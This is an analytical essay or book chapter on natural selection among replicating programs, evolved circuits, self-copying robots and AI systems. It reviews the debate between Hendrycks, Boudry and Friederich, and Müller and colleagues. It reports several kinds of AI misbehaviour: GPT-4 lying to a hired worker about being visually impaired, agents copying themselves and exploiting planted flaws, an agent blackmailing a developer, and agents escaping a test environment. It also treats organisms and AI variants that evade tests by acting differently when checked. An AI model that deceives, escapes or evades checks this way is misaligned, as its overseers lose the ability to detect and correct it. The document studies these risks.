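Most of the replicators described so far had little effect outside the computers they ran on. A program that controls a heater, a motor or a bank account can affect much more, and this changes the competition in four ways. The program may use electricity, hardware and money that people need. Its surroundings obey physical laws instead of rules that a designer wrote. Its effects on those surroundings can change how long its copies last. And restarting a computer won't undo the damage. Worms already show some of these changes, so the important question is how much each one affects selection.

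### Electricity, hardware and money

In Tierra, the supply of electricity did not depend on what the programs did. They competed for turns on a processor, and Ray's costs were much the same whichever program won. Mining malware, however, can draw more electricity by making an idle processor work. If it adds 100 watts to the power use of each of 10,000 computers, the owners together pay for an extra megawatt. The malware then competes with the owners much as two programs compete with each other, because it uses electricity at their expense.

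People and programs need only some of the same resources, since programs have no use for food and people can live without graphics processors. People also respond to demand by building more computers and power stations, so competition is most intense over short periods, before anyone can build more.

Money widens the competition because a program can use it to buy whichever resource it lacks. A worm with spare memory can't exchange it for processor time, but a program with money can rent a faster computer. Selection would then favor variants that earn money, provided they spend it in ways that lead to more copies.

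Money can also buy physical work. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts a test in which the Alignment Research Center gave GPT-4 a budget to see whether it could replicate itself. When GPT-4 had to solve a puzzle meant to keep bots off a website, a worker from TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, solved it instead. The worker asked whether the customer was a robot, and GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment. The model invented this excuse, but the researchers had suggested hiring someone, supplied the account and passed on the messages. The center concluded that GPT-4 could not replicate without help.

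A program that pays for its hardware needs a seller, who can refuse. In that respect, it is easier to stop than a worm, which takes over machines without permission.

### Physics that nobody wrote into the rules

In a simulation, selection can exploit only what the software calculates, including its bugs, as it did with Feldt's braking programs. On real hardware, it can also exploit physical effects that the software doesn't calculate. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) ran a genetic algorithm on a chip that a user can rewire by loading a string of bits. He used a 100-cell corner of the chip, where 1,800 bits determined what each cell did and which neighbors it took input from.

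The circuit had to distinguish a tone at 1,000 cycles per second from one at 10,000 by holding its output at 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. Thompson provided neither a clock, which would have made this easy, nor any outside components that could time the signal. Each cell responds in a few nanoseconds, roughly 100,000 times faster than the tones vary, and many people thought the task was impossible.

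Thompson started with 50 random strings. A computer loaded each one onto the chip, played ten half-second bursts of two tones in random order and measured the output. The score was based on the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones. An earlier scoring method, based only on whether the output was above or below the threshold for a digital 1, had failed because it didn't reward small improvements. Avida's populations likewise failed to evolve EQU when simpler functions earned no reward.

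The best circuit in the first generation produced a constant 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 220, the best one was mostly copying its input to its output. By generation 3,500, the circuit's behavior looked right except for some visible errors, the last of which were gone by about generation 4,100. The experiment took two to three weeks.

Thompson then fixed cells at constant values and found that the circuit needed 32 of them. Some of those had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he fixed them. One of them mattered a great deal, although no neighboring cell used the output he had fixed. He suggested that these cells acted on their neighbors through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic effects, but did not establish which.

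Engineers normally design digital circuits so that they can ignore such effects and treat every signal as 0 or 1. The genetic algorithm had no information about this convention, and the score did not enforce it.

The effects can also come from outside the circuit. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve oscillators, circuits that produce a regular signal. Layzell supplied ten transistors and a board of electronic switches that could connect them in any combination. The target was a signal of 25,000 cycles per second, produced without the capacitors that engineers normally use for timing. Random networks of transistors hardly ever oscillate, so he also rewarded any strong output, even noise.

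Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target. But some circuits earned high scores without oscillating steadily. They seem to have been amplifying radio signals from nearby PCs, using the metal tracks on the circuit board as an aerial. Those signals were stable enough during the computer's two-millisecond measurement to score well. Many of these circuits also responded when someone's hand came close, which confirmed that they had the very high input resistance a receiver would need.

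Other circuits depended on the equipment in the room. Some worked only while the oscilloscope measuring them was plugged in, because it gave them a path to ground. Some oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

These experiments used the breeder setting, since a person wrote each score, but nobody listed what the circuits could use to raise it. Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not have produced the radio, because its author would have had to decide beforehand which signals existed and how they affected the circuit. A simulation of the working oscillators failed to oscillate, even though it included the stray electrical effects that the researchers expected.

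Dharna and colleagues conclude that if a system can achieve its goal by reaching outside its sandbox, it will. The oscillator experiment supports only the weaker claim that it sometimes will, since the same score and the same room also produced ten real oscillators.

Such solutions are also hard to copy successfully. Thompson's circuit worked over the ten-degree temperature range in which it evolved, but made errors when the chip was hotter or colder. When he loaded the best circuit into another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another circuit from the population scored within 0.1% of perfect there, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

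Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, found a larger loss on modern chips. They evolved a circuit that produced pulses and loaded it onto three other chips of the same model. Two produced no measurable output, and the third produced a signal with a completely different frequency. Warming the original chip to 62°C greatly raised the frequency and then stopped the output. The output returned to normal when the chip cooled.

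Selection could make only limited use of unplanned physical effects in software that spreads, because a program that relies on one chip's quirks leaves few descendants on other chips, even though its bits copy perfectly. Selection across many machines would favor effects that most of them share. Thompson proposed to encourage this by testing each circuit on about ten chips held at different temperatures, though he was not certain it would work.

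Evolution on real hardware can produce useful behavior. Thompson and Husbands evolved analog circuits that steered a physical robot to a target it could not see from most positions.

### A thought experiment about 10,000 chargers

In this thought experiment, a company operates 10,000 battery chargers in people's garages. At the start, 9,900 use a standard setting and 100 use another, called the quiet setting. Each week, the company resets 20% of the chargers with the standard setting and 10% of those with the quiet one. Each reset charger then copies the setting of a random charger that the company did not reset that week.

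If x is the quiet setting's share, 0.9x of the fleet keeps it through the week and 0.8(1 − x) keeps the standard setting. The reset chargers copy the two settings in those proportions, so the new share is

x′ = 0.9x / (0.9x + 0.8(1 − x))

This is the replicator equation with fitnesses of 0.9 and 0.8. The quiet setting's odds start at 1 to 99 and grow by a factor of 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, each week. The odds are even at about 39 weeks (ln 99 / ln 1.125).

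| Week | Share with the quiet setting | Share of the fleet reset that week |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 19.9% |
| 10 | 3.2% | 19.7% |
| 20 | 9.6% | 19.0% |
| 30 | 25.7% | 17.4% |
| 39 | 50.0% | 15.0% |
| 60 | 92.2% | 10.8% |
| 78 | 99.0% | 10.1% |

The setting changes what a charger does, which affects how often the company resets it and therefore how many copies of the setting remain. This happens even though no charger has a model of the company or the people who work there.

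Suppose the company resets any charger that reports overheating. The quiet setting might charge batteries more gently, so they overheat less often. Or it might check the temperature less often, so the charger misses half the cases. If both versions halve the number of resets, they spread equally fast. The company sees the same fall in reports whether the fleet has become safer or more dangerous, and would need a separate thermometer to tell which.

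Eiben, Ellers and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Evolution*, consider a similar problem in robots that evolve. They think robots are more likely to escape control by no longer sharing their operating data than by finding a secret way to reproduce. They suggest giving every robot a recorder like an aircraft's flight recorder. They also imagine robots that people are reluctant to switch off because the robots have big eyes or make appealing sounds. Such features could spread because of people's reactions, even if the robots didn't understand those reactions.

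Software could already change its own chances of survival, as the Welchia worm did when it fixed the flaw that had let it in. When software can act on the physical world, this feedback can also run through batteries and people's decisions, which makes it harder to notice from inside the computer system.

The company can easily change the result, however. If every reset charger instead loaded the standard setting from the factory, the number of chargers with the quiet setting would fall by 10% each week. Of 100 chargers that started with it, fewer than two would still have it after 39 weeks. But if the company waited until half the fleet used the quiet setting, bringing that share below 1% would take 38 weeks.

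A quiet setting that started on a single charger would disappear by chance almost half the time, but if it started on 100, that risk would be negligible.

### Damage that outlasts a restart

When a population in Tierra died out, Ray could load the ancestor and begin again. Physical damage can't be undone this way. Resetting a charger, for example, restores its settings but does not repair a battery that has overheated.

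Stuxnet, a worm that security researchers discovered in 2010, damaged physical equipment. It spread between Windows computers, including through USB drives, and looked for Siemens industrial controllers. Its target was the equipment running centrifuges at a uranium enrichment plant in Natanz, Iran, where it changed the centrifuges' speed while showing operators recordings of normal readings. Outside analysts estimated that it damaged about 1,000 centrifuges. Engineers could remove the worm and restore the controllers' software, but they had to replace the broken centrifuges.

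Stuxnet physically damaged centrifuges, but it reproduced only by copying its code onto computers that people had already built. The damage did not help it spread, and damage that engineers noticed could lead them to look for the worm. There was therefore no selection for better sabotage. People designed that part of the program, as they did the false readings.

If harm to physical things does affect copying, as it could among the chargers, irreversible mistakes also affect how evolution proceeds, because selection needs many failures. Thompson had tested about 200,000 circuits by generation 4,100, which was practical because no arrangement of the cells could damage the chip. If one test in 1,000 had destroyed it, he would have needed about 200 chips.

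A variant that quickly destroys its own machine leaves few copies, so selection removes it. Selection does not remove variants that do damage only after they have copied themselves, or only to someone else's property.

### Why bodies are slower to copy than code

If a program doubled every hour and had unlimited computers, it would go from one machine to more than a million in 20 hours. If only a million suitable machines existed and people added 10% a year, the program would take more than seven years to double again after filling them all. Making more hardware takes materials, energy and factories, and a modern chip factory takes years to build and depends on specialized machines and chemicals from many suppliers.

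Research on self-copying machines has largely followed two separate lines, both of which von Neumann began. One treats copying as a matter of information, and the other studies machines that move and join physical parts (Sipper, 2005).

*Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata* (Burks, 1969) describes the physical version of von Neumann's constructor as a machine floating on an endless lake among unlimited spare parts. The parts, which drift about at random, include switches, girders, sensors, and devices that move, cut and weld. The machine identifies the parts it needs as they come past and assembles them according to a description stored on a tape. The tape is a zigzag of girders, where an extra girder sticking out of a joint stands for 1 and a joint without one stands for 0. The machine can therefore copy its description using the same kinds of parts it uses for its body.

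This design shows how a machine can organize its own reproduction, but it avoids most of the difficulty of making hardware by assuming an endless supply of finished parts. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a 2004 book by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, points out that von Neumann also ignored force and energy. He planned to deal with fuel later, perhaps by adding a battery. According to *From Idea to Reality*, his architecture has no system for maintaining itself, so outside damage could easily disable it.

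Von Neumann soon moved from the lake to a grid of squares, each in one of 29 states. Burks explains that motion had complicated the model without adding much to the understanding of organization and control. Even on the grid, one machine with its tape would have filled about 200,000 squares, and the first computer implementation did not appear until 1995.

Von Neumann's constructor could build everything, but a machine can copy itself without that ability. Penrose's blocks copied only a simple arrangement. But a machine still needs a supply of every part it can't make. If a robot could make 90 of its 100 parts and people had stored 1,000 sets of the other ten, the population would stop growing after 1,000 new robots.

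Computer chips are especially difficult for a self-copying machine to make. A 1980 NASA study proposed a factory that would copy itself on the Moon using lunar rock and sunlight. The study described a chip factory for it, but said that sending the chips from Earth might be more practical.

### Robots that reproduce

Robots have evolved mainly in simulation. In 2000, the GOLEM project evolved robots' bodies and control programs on a computer and then built the results. Selection ended before the physical robots were built, so they could not evolve to use physical effects that the simulation left out.

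In 2005, robots made of cubes called Molecubes assembled copies of themselves from more cubes. As Eiben and colleagues point out, the copies were identical and had no inherited description that could change. The robots therefore couldn't evolve, like program A after it had filled the memory.

In other projects, the robots had heritable differences but relied on people or other machines to build them. In experiments reported in 2012 and 2015, researchers built and tested successive generations of robots, but only one robot existed at a time. The Robot Baby Project of 2016 put parents and offspring in the same environment. In 2019, the Autonomous Robot Evolution project built robots with sensors without manual assembly.

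In such a system, a computer first mixes or changes the parents' descriptions. Printers then make the body parts, and robot arms add processors, batteries, sensors and motors from a store of ready-made parts. The control software is loaded last. Eiben and colleagues explain that the store is necessary because no 3D printer could make a working robot with all these components. The offspring therefore inherit a design, but people supply the parts that are hardest to make and the machinery that assembles the robots.

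Having to build the robots also limits which ones can evolve. Engineers on the project found that many robots that work in simulation can't be built or malfunction in reality. According to OODA Loop, Mike Angus, who designed hardware for the project, said that bringing evolution into hardware is one of the field's greatest challenges.

Eiben and colleagues predicted in 2021 that the first robots able to reproduce and evolve at least partly on their own would probably arrive within a decade. As of 2026, no publicly known robot makes a complete copy of itself, including its processor, battery and motors, from raw materials. Assembling copies from finished parts is much easier, and an evolving population could begin with robots that do this if someone kept supplying the parts.

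Slow construction would limit robot evolution. The Avida populations that could earn rewards for all nine functions tried an average of 12.2 million different programs. A facility that completed one robot every four hours would need about 5,600 years to try that many. Selection would also be less reliable because the robot populations would be small.

### Getting hardware without building it

The main way around these limits is for software to spread on machines that people build. Biological viruses similarly use the machinery of cells they could not have made. A worm, or an agent that copies a model to another computer, needs only a working machine and a way to get in. It doesn't have to spend years building factories and making chips, because its environment already includes them.

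The physical world therefore limits the number of machines far more than it limits selection among the programs on them. In the thought experiment, the quiet setting's share rises from 1% to 99% even though the company never adds a charger. These cases combine abilities that the table lists separately.

| Case | Acts on physical things | Builds its hardware | Physical effects influence copying |
|---|---|---|---|
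| Stuxnet | Yes | No | No sign that damage helped it spread |
| Quiet setting on the chargers (thought experiment) | Yes | No | Yes, by changing how often the company resets chargers |
| Molecube robots | Yes | Yes, from supplied cubes | Yes, but every copy is alike |
| Autonomous Robot Evolution robots | Yes | No, a facility assembles them | Yes, when parents are chosen by how they behave |

Software can cause more hardware to be built without controlling a factory. Suppose a manufacturer sells two versions of a cleaning robot and makes more of whichever one customers return less often. That version's software gains copies, each in a new robot. People do the selecting here, as in the breeder setting, though the manufacturer may not know which feature of the software led to fewer returns. For a while, software that only hides dirt might sell as well as software that cleans well.

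Software that depends on factories to make the machines it runs on leaves people with some control, because they can stop making the machines or load different software. But stopping production would have no immediate effect on a program spreading among a million existing devices.

### The case for worrying about simple robots

Eiben and colleagues argue that evolving robots could cause serious harm with only an animal's level of intelligence, because robots have bodies and might work together as ants and wasps do. People who doubt that superintelligence will arrive soon could still accept this argument.

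Robots that copy themselves could be dangerous in three ways. They might multiply until they used up local space, energy or materials. They might get better at an assigned task in ways that hurt people, for example by dismantling houses for stone or cutting up car tires for rubber. Or they might come to dominate people because they were intellectually or physically superior, or more emotionally stable.

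The argument about tasks has the best experimental support, at least in principle. Layzell's apparent radio receivers earned high scores in a way he had not considered. A robot scored on how much stone it collects might similarly raise its score by taking apart the wall of a house, and it would not need to understand what a house is. But it would need the strength and skill to do this, and the evolved circuits provide no evidence about how easily those would arise.

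The comparison with locusts is weaker. A locust can turn a crop into more locusts because plants contain the materials it needs and its body can process them. A robot that runs on electricity and needs finished processors can't build copies of itself from plants. Such robots might still exhaust a local power supply, but their numbers would depend on deliveries of parts. Uncontrolled multiplication would require a major advance in manufacturing, even if it required little intelligence.

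The claim about low intelligence fits the danger of domination less well. Robots would need considerable intelligence to gain influence by understanding and anticipating situations better than people do. Robots with animal-level intelligence might dominate through numbers or strength, but that would again require large-scale production.

Eiben and colleagues admit that their concerns may seem far-fetched, but they argue for planning early because waiting until problems arise would probably be too late. Their most practical proposal is to allow robots to reproduce only in a few central facilities, where people could limit their numbers, test each new robot and shut down production. This relies on robot bodies being hard to build, so it would do much less to control software that can spread to ordinary computers.

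They also propose simulations, which they call a "crystal ball", to warn people where evolution was heading. They acknowledge that no one can currently predict how real robots will evolve, but note that weather and epidemic forecasts are useful without being exact. Another proposal is to give robots values that make them avoid risky goals. Those values could change between generations, so people would have to check that each new robot still had them.

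Robots are easier to inspect than animals because a computer can record every robot's description and family tree. Eiben and colleagues suggest examining a new robot's description before building it and destroying the description if it fails a safety test. Thompson's circuit shows a limit to this method. He had all 1,800 bits and a complete diagram of the connections, but he had to test the real chip to learn that some apparently disconnected cells mattered.

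## Whether selection among AI systems would produce dangerous ones

Eiben and colleagues were concerned with robots that reproduce. In his 2023 paper, Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, applies evolutionary reasoning to AI systems of every kind, including products that companies build, sell and replace. He argues that the most influential AI systems of the future will probably have no motive to cooperate with people, even if nobody designs them that way and some developers build safe ones. His argument has four steps:

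1. AI systems differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some spread more than others.
2. Selection therefore favors whatever helps a system spread.
3. What helps a system spread is usually selfish behavior.
4. Companies and countries in competition with each other will not prevent this.

### Products that people copy

Hendrycks expects AI systems to vary because armies, companies and private users want different things from them. He counts as inheritance any process that makes later systems resemble earlier ones, including updating an old system, imitating a rival's or reusing its training data. His example is web browsers, where some designs spread and others disappeared although no browser copied itself. Chrome gained users by adding features, while Internet Explorer lost users, and Microsoft then built its next browser on the technology underlying Chrome.

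AI systems clearly meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, but so do cars and telephones, so meeting them is weak evidence of danger. Boudry and Friederich accept that products in a market can satisfy the conditions but regard them as a bare minimum. They use Godfrey-Smith's idea of a Darwinian space, which places populations by how closely they resemble a textbook case of natural selection. Its dimensions include how accurately individuals are copied and whether success depends on an individual's own features or on accidents. Most computer viruses are a marginal case because their copies don't vary.

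AI development differs from the textbook case in at least three ways:

| Feature | Textbook natural selection | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Source of changes | Mostly small, random errors | Engineers' planned changes, often large |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | From many systems, including competitors' |
| What decides which variants spread | The environment, with no foresight | Developers, customers and regulators |

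Planned changes do not weaken selection, because they affect only the transmission term in the Price equation. But if engineers redesign most of a system each time, later versions inherit little, so the effects of selection accumulate less. Boudry and Friederich consider the last row the most important, since breeders can favor traits that selection in the wild would remove.

### What people select for

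Hendrycks takes his examples of selfishness from animals, such as the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal eats the ant and becomes the fluke's next host. An AI system could also spread through traits that don't benefit people. Users might adopt a system that only seems useful. They might also keep one because daily operations have come to depend on it so much that turning it off would be inconvenient, and remove a rival that is easy to turn off.

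Hendrycks's technical sense of "selfish" is too broad to support a conclusion about danger on its own. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* applies it even to a system that helps people build successors that are more intelligent and harder to understand.

Boudry and Friederich also find that Hendrycks shifts between meanings of "natural selection". He starts from a definition that includes breeding but bases his expectation of selfishness on wild animals. Hendrycks set aside the distinction between natural selection and breeding because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree about the theory but think the distinction determines which traits will spread. They are right, because the replicator equation contains each variant's fitness but not the reasons for it.

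Some writers compare AI systems to domesticated animals, using control of reproduction as the test of domestication. By this test, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most choose their own mates. People decide which AI systems to build and release, and GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by copying itself and competing with other models. If developers reject systems that seem power-hungry or deceitful, those traits lower fitness, just as aggression does in most breeds of dog. The 2026 paper *Instrumental succession* makes the related point that people's drives come from a history of reproduction, whereas AI systems were engineered.

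Domestication does not guarantee that a system is safe. Boudry and Friederich note that an army might select AI systems for being lethal, and that some dogs bred for aggression attack their owners. Their argument shows that selection can produce docile systems, but whether it does depends on what people want and what they can detect.

Boudry observes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that commercial pressure has made AI systems obedient and helpful, even to the point of flattery. But this flattery also supports Hendrycks's warning that people reward a system for statements they believe to be true, and so reward false ones when they are mistaken. In Sober's terms, there is selection for answers that people like, and selection of accurate answers only as far as people like them or can recognize them.

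### Whether competition takes the choice away

Hendrycks's strongest reason for thinking that people will not prevent selfishness in AI systems is that systems with looser rules can outcompete those with stricter ones. If one company tells its system never to break the law and a less careful competitor tells its own not to get caught, the competitor's system has all the same options and more, so it should do better whenever breaking the law is an advantage.

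Detection can reverse the advantage that AI systems gain by breaking rules. Suppose that companies copy whichever systems earn the most, and that breaking rules raises a system's number of copies by 10% per round. If regulators then force companies to withdraw 15% of the rule-breaking copies each round, the fitness of the rule-breakers is 1.10 × 0.85 = 0.935, compared with 1 for systems that obey the rules, so the rule-breakers die out. Any withdrawal rate above about 9.1% would have the same result.

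But a variant that breaks rules and is harder to catch might lose only 3% of its copies. Its fitness would be 1.10 × 0.97 = 1.067, and it could grow from 1% of the systems to half in about 71 rounds. Enforcement would have removed the rule-breakers that were easy to catch and left those that were harder to catch. So competition doesn't always favor rule-breaking, but partial enforcement can favor variants that conceal it.

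Hendrycks also argues from the history of AI that developers gave up some understanding of their systems at each stage in exchange for performance. The chess program Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero taught itself to play, and it is much harder to find out why it makes a particular move. Later, language models had abilities that their developers had not expected.

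Boudry and Friederich reply by citing technologies that became safer under competition. Airlines compete partly on safety, and one that neglects it can lose its customers. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed serious security failures at Pan Am and contributed to its bankruptcy. Some critics of nuclear power expected competition to produce cheap and dangerous reactors, but nuclear power became one of the safest sources per unit of energy. Regulation and liability law helped make these industries safer.

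These examples refute the claim that competition must erode safety. But a plane crash is easy to see and to trace to an airline, whereas customers may never learn that an AI system misled them. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI also has far more uses than a reactor and that its makers understand it less well, but they think neither difference would create selection for selfishness. That seems right for failures that people notice. When people can't tell a safe system from one that only looks safe, their preference for safety has much less effect on which one spreads.

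### The warning about evolvable AI

The terms "breeder setting" and "ecosystem setting" come from *Evolvable AI*, a paper published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026. In it, Viktor Müller, who studies the evolution of viruses, Luc Steels, an AI researcher, and Eörs Szathmáry, co-author of *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, ask what would allow AI systems to evolve and how those systems would then behave. They argue that in the ecosystem setting selfish replication reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems. Tierra's parasites, hyperparasites and cheaters are good evidence that such behavior can arise, but one family of programs can't establish that it always will.

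They think current methods are moving toward uncontrolled evolution but, unlike Hendrycks, do not claim that market competition already amounts to it. They also think the danger could arrive well before AI reaches human-level intelligence. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals without any intelligence. It adds that AI systems and people share resources, so an efficient self-replicating system will sooner or later take some that people need to survive.

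Rabies and computer worms both support the claim that harm doesn't require intelligence. The claim about vital resources is weaker, because the number of copies of a program still depends on machines that people build.

#### Why cleverness might differ from milk

Müller and colleagues think the comparison with domestic animals is falsely reassuring. In a passage Boudry quotes, they explain that breeders chose traits such as fur color or the taste of milk, which didn't affect people's ability to control the animals. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, the advantage that lets people control animals.

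Boudry answers with the example of chess computers, which people have selected for playing strength for decades. They now far surpass every human player but are no harder to control, which shows that ability does not bring a desire to dominate. But a chess program can only choose moves, so playing better does not make it harder to delete. When an agent that writes code and operates computers improves, it gets better at the skills an escape would require. Selection for ability could therefore make control harder without creating any wish to escape, because the same mistake in an agent's instructions or security would have larger effects.

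#### Many breeders

Müller and colleagues also object that nobody controls copying centrally when anyone can download and modify a model. A company may select for docility, but platforms may favor versions that hold users' attention or get past filters, and hostile users may favor versions that are better at attacking others. Boudry replies that this is still breeding, since thousands of farmers and dog owners with their own preferences produced medieval crops and dog breeds without a central plan. He adds that varied preferences should make it less likely that all systems become selfish in the same way.

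He is right that many breeders are not the same as none. But when there are thousands of breeders, each can change only a small part of the population. Even though people make all the choices, the result may be a trend that nobody chose, that most of them regret, and that nobody can reverse.

#### How close current systems are

The main technical example in the dispute is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system that improves coding agents, which are programs that write code. It picks an agent from an archive, has a language model produce a modified version and tests it. The changes can also improve the agents' ability to modify themselves. Müller and colleagues think such systems are moving closer to the ecosystem setting. Boudry points out that an agent's chance of leaving descendants depends on its scores on two sets of programming problems that people chose. However inventive the system's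 changes are, this puts it in the breeder setting, along with AlphaEvolve.

Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes another way evolving AI could outpace biological evolution. Bacteria can acquire antibiotic resistance by taking genes from unrelated bacteria, without waiting for the right mutation. Müller and colleagues suggest that a language model could similarly identify an ability it lacks, find code that provides it and add that code to itself. This would speed up adaptation but would not by itself move a system out of human control.

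### Ofria's organisms and the test they learned to pass

Charles Ofria, one of the researchers behind the EQU experiment in Avida, accidentally showed how a safety check can become a selection pressure, as Lehman and colleagues recount. Ofria was studying how digital organisms cope with high mutation rates. His organisms could copy themselves faster if they performed certain tasks, and he wanted to remove this source of improvement to study resistance to mutation separately.

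Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment. If the mutant copied itself faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Copying rates in the population stayed constant at first, as Ofria expected, but then began to rise.

Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Some organisms had evolved that did not copy themselves when they received those inputs. They passed the test, returned to the population and copied themselves quickly there. None of them had a model of Ofria or of the test. A mutation had made their copying depend on the inputs, and he had deleted the fast-copying mutants whose copying did not.

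Ofria then used the same random mix of inputs in the test as in the main environment, so organisms could not use the inputs to tell the two apart. This helped, but copying rates still rose. Some organisms now performed the helpful tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had an even chance of seeming slow in the test, and if it passed, its descendants could benefit from the tasks about half the time.

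A simple model shows why performing the tasks half the time works well. Suppose the tasks make copying 10% faster, and a mutant performs them with probability p. It passes a single test with probability 1 − p. Afterward it copies 10% × p faster on average, so by Haldane's rule its line has about a 0.2 × p chance of surviving. The chance of both passing and surviving is

0.2 × p × (1 − p)

A mutant's chance of success depends on p, the probability that it performs the tasks, and is highest at p = ½, where it is 5%. A mutant that always performs the tasks never passes the test, and one that performs them a tenth of the time succeeds only 1.8% of the time. If the system tested each mutant five times and deleted it after any fast result, the best value of p for the mutant would fall to one sixth and its chance of success to about 1.3%, so more testing makes evasion rarer but doesn't eliminate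 it.

Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and deleting any organism that would have copied faster than its ancestors. The system measured these rates in the population itself, so organisms could no longer do well by behaving differently during a test.

### How far this carries over to AI systems

Any test that decides which variants people copy will also favor variants that pass it without having the desired trait, provided that such variants arise and their copies inherit the ability. This applies to AI systems as much as to Ofria's organisms. Those organisms concealed their speed without any motive, which weakens Boudry and Friederich's objection that an AI system would hide selfish traits only if it were already selfish.

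But the comparison holds only for some hidden traits. Ofria's organisms left more descendants by copying themselves faster outside the test. A hidden trait in an AI system spreads in the same way only if it leads people to copy the system more often or lets the system copy itself. Flattery could do this, as could breaking rules profitably and discreetly. A hidden flaw that might one day cause a disaster usually wouldn't, because it brings no benefit before then. Testing might fail to remove such a flaw, but selection would not favor it. It would spread only by being copied along with useful traits, like the author's name in the fast copying program.

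Ofria's organisms also went through many generations under the same test, whereas AI companies release far fewer models and can change their tests between releases. Boudry and Friederich argue that deception would count as a product of natural selection only if it increased over many generations without developers responding effectively. Ofria eventually responded effectively, but his first correction was not enough. He noticed the problem only because copying rates he expected to stay constant were rising, a warning that a developer relying on test results alone would not have had.

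Boudry claims that competition is improving safety, citing an analysis in which newer models score better on tests of alignment, meaning how well a system's behavior fits people's intentions. We should expect better scores if systems are becoming safer, but also if developers are selecting for behavior that does well on the tests. Observations from ordinary use could help separate these explanations, provided they play no part in deciding which models to release.

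### The exchange of July 2026

Boudry also published a shorter version of his case as a commentary in PNAS, arguing that AI is not yet close to a dangerous Darwinian regime. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) responded on July 2 with arguments about testing, deception, recent replication experiments and precaution.

#### Rare failures

Müller and colleagues argue that breeding AI systems could be dangerous even while people keep control of copying. Complex systems are too hard to understand by examining their internal workings, so people will have to judge them by their behavior, and behavioral tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures.

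A system that fails badly once in 100,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of completing a 10,000-task test without a bad failure. If it then performed 10 million tasks after release, it would fail badly about 100 times. Completing all 10,000 test tasks without a bad failure shows only, with 95% confidence, that the rate of such failures is below about 3 in 10,000.

Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that breeders judged animals by appearance and behavior for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. That shows the method can work, but it isn't always safe, and his paper with Friederich mentions potato varieties that turned out to be poisonous. A company that distributes one faulty model to millions of users can spread a mistake much faster than a potato breeder could. So Müller and colleagues have a good argument about accidents, and it doesn't depend on selection for selfishness.

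#### Deception

Müller and colleagues say that deception gives AI systems leverage over people, whether it evolved or came from training. A system might use this leverage to gain further abilities, including the ability to copy itself with heritable differences, which would make uncontrolled evolution possible. They cite a magazine article about an AI agent that blackmailed a developer. Each step is possible, but one case of blackmail is weak evidence for the whole sequence.

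Boudry doubts that current language models deceive anyone in the biological sense. A moth doesn't intend to mislead birds with its wing markings, but the markings spread because they mislead birds. A language model produces deceptive text because it learned from human writing, and whether it is copied doesn't depend on the deception succeeding. If a company notices the behavior, it retrains the model, which makes deception a disadvantage.

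This is a good reason not to treat every deceptive answer as a sign of evolved selfishness. It is less reassuring about control, because a false answer misleads anyone who relies on it, whatever caused it, and retraining selects only against deception that people detect.

#### Replication and escape

Müller and colleagues cite two experiments, by Pan's group and Palisade Research, in which AI agents copied themselves, as evidence that the danger is near. They write that AI systems have replicated without explicit prompting and made unauthorized copies by exploiting weaknesses in other machines. But in the trials of 32 models, Pan's group told each agent to copy itself, and Palisade's researchers planted the flaws that their agents exploited. Müller and colleagues concede that none of this resulted from evolution.

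A reader of *What Does AI Want?* pointed out that in July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This counts against Boudry's description of AI as completely domesticated, at least if domestication includes reliable confinement. But the reader's account does not show that the agents had inherited differences that affected which ones spread. People can therefore lose control of what agents do while still deciding which models get copied, and control over copying is what separates the breeder setting from the ecosystem setting.

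#### If some systems went feral

Both sides agree that AI systems copying themselves without supervision would be dangerous. Boudry thinks such copying will probably happen at some point, through an accident or a malicious release. He expects an arms race like the one between malware and antivirus software, which has lasted for decades without a true catastrophe, and notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts.

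Malware and parasites are less reassuring comparisons than they seem. People wrote nearly all the new versions of malware, so its history is a poor guide to programs that can adapt on their own. The parasites we can observe are those whose hosts survived, which leaves out any that wiped out their hosts. Selection doesn't prevent a replicator from ruining the resource it depends on, as happened with the greedy programs that shared a pool of credit.

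Boudry also believes that self-serving drives would take many generations of selection in the wild to develop. That may be true of something like an animal's survival instinct. But Tierra's first parasites arose from a single mutation, and a program can take other programs' resources without having drives.

He and Friederich add that superintelligent systems would plan their own evolution instead of evolving by blind selection. A single system in control of all its copies might do this. If several systems made their own plans, the plans that led to more copies would still spread, unless the systems could agree on limits and enforce them.

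#### Precaution

Müller and colleagues consider it unacceptable to plan for anything less than the worst outcomes in the range of expert opinion, since some experts think AI could lead to the collapse of society. They appeal to the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage.

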